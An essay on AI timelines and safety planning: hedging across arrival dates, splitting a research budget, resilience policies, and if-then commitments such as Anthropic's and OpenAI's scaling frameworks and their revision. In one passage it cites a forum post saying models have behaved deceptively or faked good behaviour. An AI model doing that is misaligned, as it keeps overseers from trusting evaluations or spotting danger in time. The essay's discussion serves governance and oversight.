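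Other work is more valuable when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner prevents more wasted effort. Skills and well-run organisations built early can be used for longer. Recruits can bring in further recruits, so an hour of early recruitment might produce a hundred hours of later work. Research that has to proceed in a fixed sequence of steps also needs an early start, but Ord didn't know how early.

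The value of recruitment depends heavily on the time left. According to Forethought, the effective altruism movement has grown by 10–25% a year. At 20% a year, a field becomes six times as large in ten years but only 1.4 times as large in two.

When Ord wrote, surveys suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended putting more emphasis on growth and setting direction for a decade, then doing more specialised research. That decade has passed, and many forecasts now give a much earlier date, so his argument favours specialised research more than it did.

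But he sets his schedule by counting back from an arrival date that nobody knows. Someone should still be recruiting students if they expect AI in 2045, but should probably stop if they expect it in 2028. Waiting for the problems to become clear is also risky because, as Collingridge described, companies and governments may by then be unwilling to change course.

### Hedging across dates

One person can't easily prepare both for AI arriving in 2028 and for it arriving in 2045, but a community can assign different people to each date. Ord argued for this division of work in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. His median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from three to a hundred years away. In August he still gave 2038 but couldn't rule out arrival within nine months, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him.

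Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments and academics hedge too little, but that people already working on AI risk may have started to bet. If AI then arrives late, they will have neglected slow projects, and the public may have stopped listening to them.

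His example of a slow project is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He put the chance that transformative AI would come first at 20%, so the book kept 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone put that chance at 60%, the book would keep only 40%, and it would be worth writing only if its full value were at least 2.5 times that of the best quick project.

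A funder can hedge by splitting one budget. Suppose a fund has $100 million to divide between two-year projects, such as testing current models for dangerous behaviour, and ten-year projects, such as founding a research field. Neither kind helps if human-level AI arrives before the work is finished. Two-year projects help most if AI arrives fairly soon after they end, because much of their work will eventually go out of date. The table gives the benefit of each doubling of spending, in arbitrary units.

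| | AI within 2 years | AI in 2–10 years | AI after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year projects | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Ten-year projects | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the chances of the three outcomes are 10%, 40% and 50%, each doubling of spending is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.1 for two-year projects and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for ten-year ones. When every doubling brings the same benefit, the best split is proportional to these two numbers, or $46 million and $54 million. The next table compares this split with the best splits under earlier and later forecasts. The last column shows the loss from an even split, as an equivalent cut in the fund's total budget.

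| Forecast | Chances of the three outcomes | Two-year projects | Ten-year projects | Cost of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30%, 60%, 10% | $83 million | $17 million | 22% |
| Mixed | 10%, 40%, 50% | $46 million | $54 million | Under 1% |
| Late | 2%, 18%, 80% | $28 million | $72 million | 10% |

An even split is never the best choice here, but it is never disastrous. If the fund instead followed the early forecast and the mixed one turned out to be right, it would lose the equivalent of 31% of its budget.

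The fund should also consider what other donors are paying for. If they spend $900 million, 80% of it on two-year projects, a fund that believes the mixed forecast should give its entire $100 million to ten-year projects. Those projects would still receive only $280 million of the combined $1 billion, when the ideal is about $540 million. Concentrating one fund's money this way can reduce the community's overall risk, even if it looks reckless for a single donor.

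Neither kind of project helps if AI arrives within two years. For that case, the fund would have to support people whose work is already useful.

It could also pay for the ten-year projects in equal annual instalments, which would leave $43 million to redirect after two years. This is close to Collingridge's own remedy for his dilemma, which Futures Garden's *Collingridge Dilemma* describes as small, correctable steps with feedback instead of grand plans. But good researchers may avoid a new field if its funding could disappear in two years, so the option to redirect the money makes the long projects less likely to succeed.

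### Measures that help on any date

Some measures are useful whenever human-level AI arrives. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should prefer these measures. They expect slow change, and Narayanan writes in his slides that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". But they want policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their forecast is wrong.

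They reject the kind of calculation in the funder example, at least for policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but catastrophes caused by AI have no comparable past cases and no precise models. The probabilities are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict in detail. They sort resilience policies into four groups and regard three of them as "no regret" policies:

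- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press.
- Building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring AI developers to be more transparent.
- Direct precautions, including early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth group of policies includes encouraging competition, releasing models that anyone can download, and having several regulators instead of one. These would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but they could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

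That is reasonable advice for policies that a government can reverse, and it could merge its regulators again, for example. But no choice about open models is robust to both views of AI. A government couldn't recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate the market and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies' safeguards failed.

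Even "no regret" policies, which help whenever human-level AI arrives, compete for money and political attention. A government could set up incident reporting within months, while rebuilding a free press might take decades, so it can't rank the two without some idea of how much time it has. If it adopted only no-regret policies, it would also give up stronger measures that make sense only if the danger is close.

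### Committing in advance

Governments and companies could keep those stronger measures in reserve until an indicator shows they are needed. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises to have particular safeguards ready once a model gains a particular dangerous ability. In its main example, the ability is guiding a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company must then prevent users from getting such advice and terrorists from stealing the model. If it can't do both, it shouldn't release or even store the model.

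People who disagree about the date can accept the same commitment to add safeguards if a model acquires a particular ability. Those who expect the ability soon will expect to need the safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than the tests. Nobody has to predict when the model will acquire the ability, as long as the tests detect it in time.

Choosing the signal is itself a research problem. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose asking experts to map how AI milestones depend on one another, then using the map to choose early warning signs.

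The trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose testing for the dangerous ability takes three months and building safeguards takes 12, and the ability depends on an indicator that doubles every seven months. The company has to start 15 months, or 2.1 doublings, before the danger point, when the indicator is at a little under a quarter of its dangerous value. If the doubling time then falls to 3.6 months, as METR's has, the company will have less than eight months to respond. To get the full 15 months, it would have had to set the trigger at about an eighteenth of the dangerous value. But a lower trigger causes more false alarms, and for most indicators nobody knows the dangerous value.

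Anthropic adopted the first such policy in 2023. It promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy led Anthropic to activate stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025.

In February 2026, though, Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to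 act, but this mostly didn't happen.

Anthropic then dropped the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that competition was part of the reason. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A trigger did affect development at OpenAI. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet that threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some work and strengthened its safeguards. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

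Both companies therefore revised their rules as their models approached the thresholds. Some revision is sensible, because in 2023 the companies had to imagine risks that they can now observe. But a company that can rewrite a commitment when it becomes hard to keep is less bound by it than outsiders might assume. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests asking what triggers people would have written in 2020. It argues that a sensible list would have included AI that behaves deceptively or fakes good behaviour, that models have now done this or come close, and that companies should therefore pause. Hindsight makes it easy to choose triggers that models have already crossed, but the exercise is a useful check on whether people have gradually become less cautious.

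A trigger shared by all companies would reduce the competitive pressure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as the common measure. Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's loss, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. It didn't specify the first threshold or what would count as proof.

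A model's perplexity is hard to dispute, but a limit based on it could miss much of the danger. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built everything from o1 to the GPT-5 series on one base model, a limit on that base model's perplexity would have missed 18 months of rapid improvement. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, and those tests would have to detect such progress.

Outsiders may also learn of a signal too late. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* observes that in a technology's early stages, sometimes only its developers know its likely consequences. METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July 2026, but it didn't publish its assessment of the acceleration until November, a delay about as long as the time horizon takes to double. To rely on such triggers, a government would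 need regular access to unreleased models and internal data.

Anyone planning to slow AI development when a warning sign appears would also need a way to do it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, warns that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole industry deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Those tools could take years to build and negotiate, so that work has to begin before the warning sign appears.
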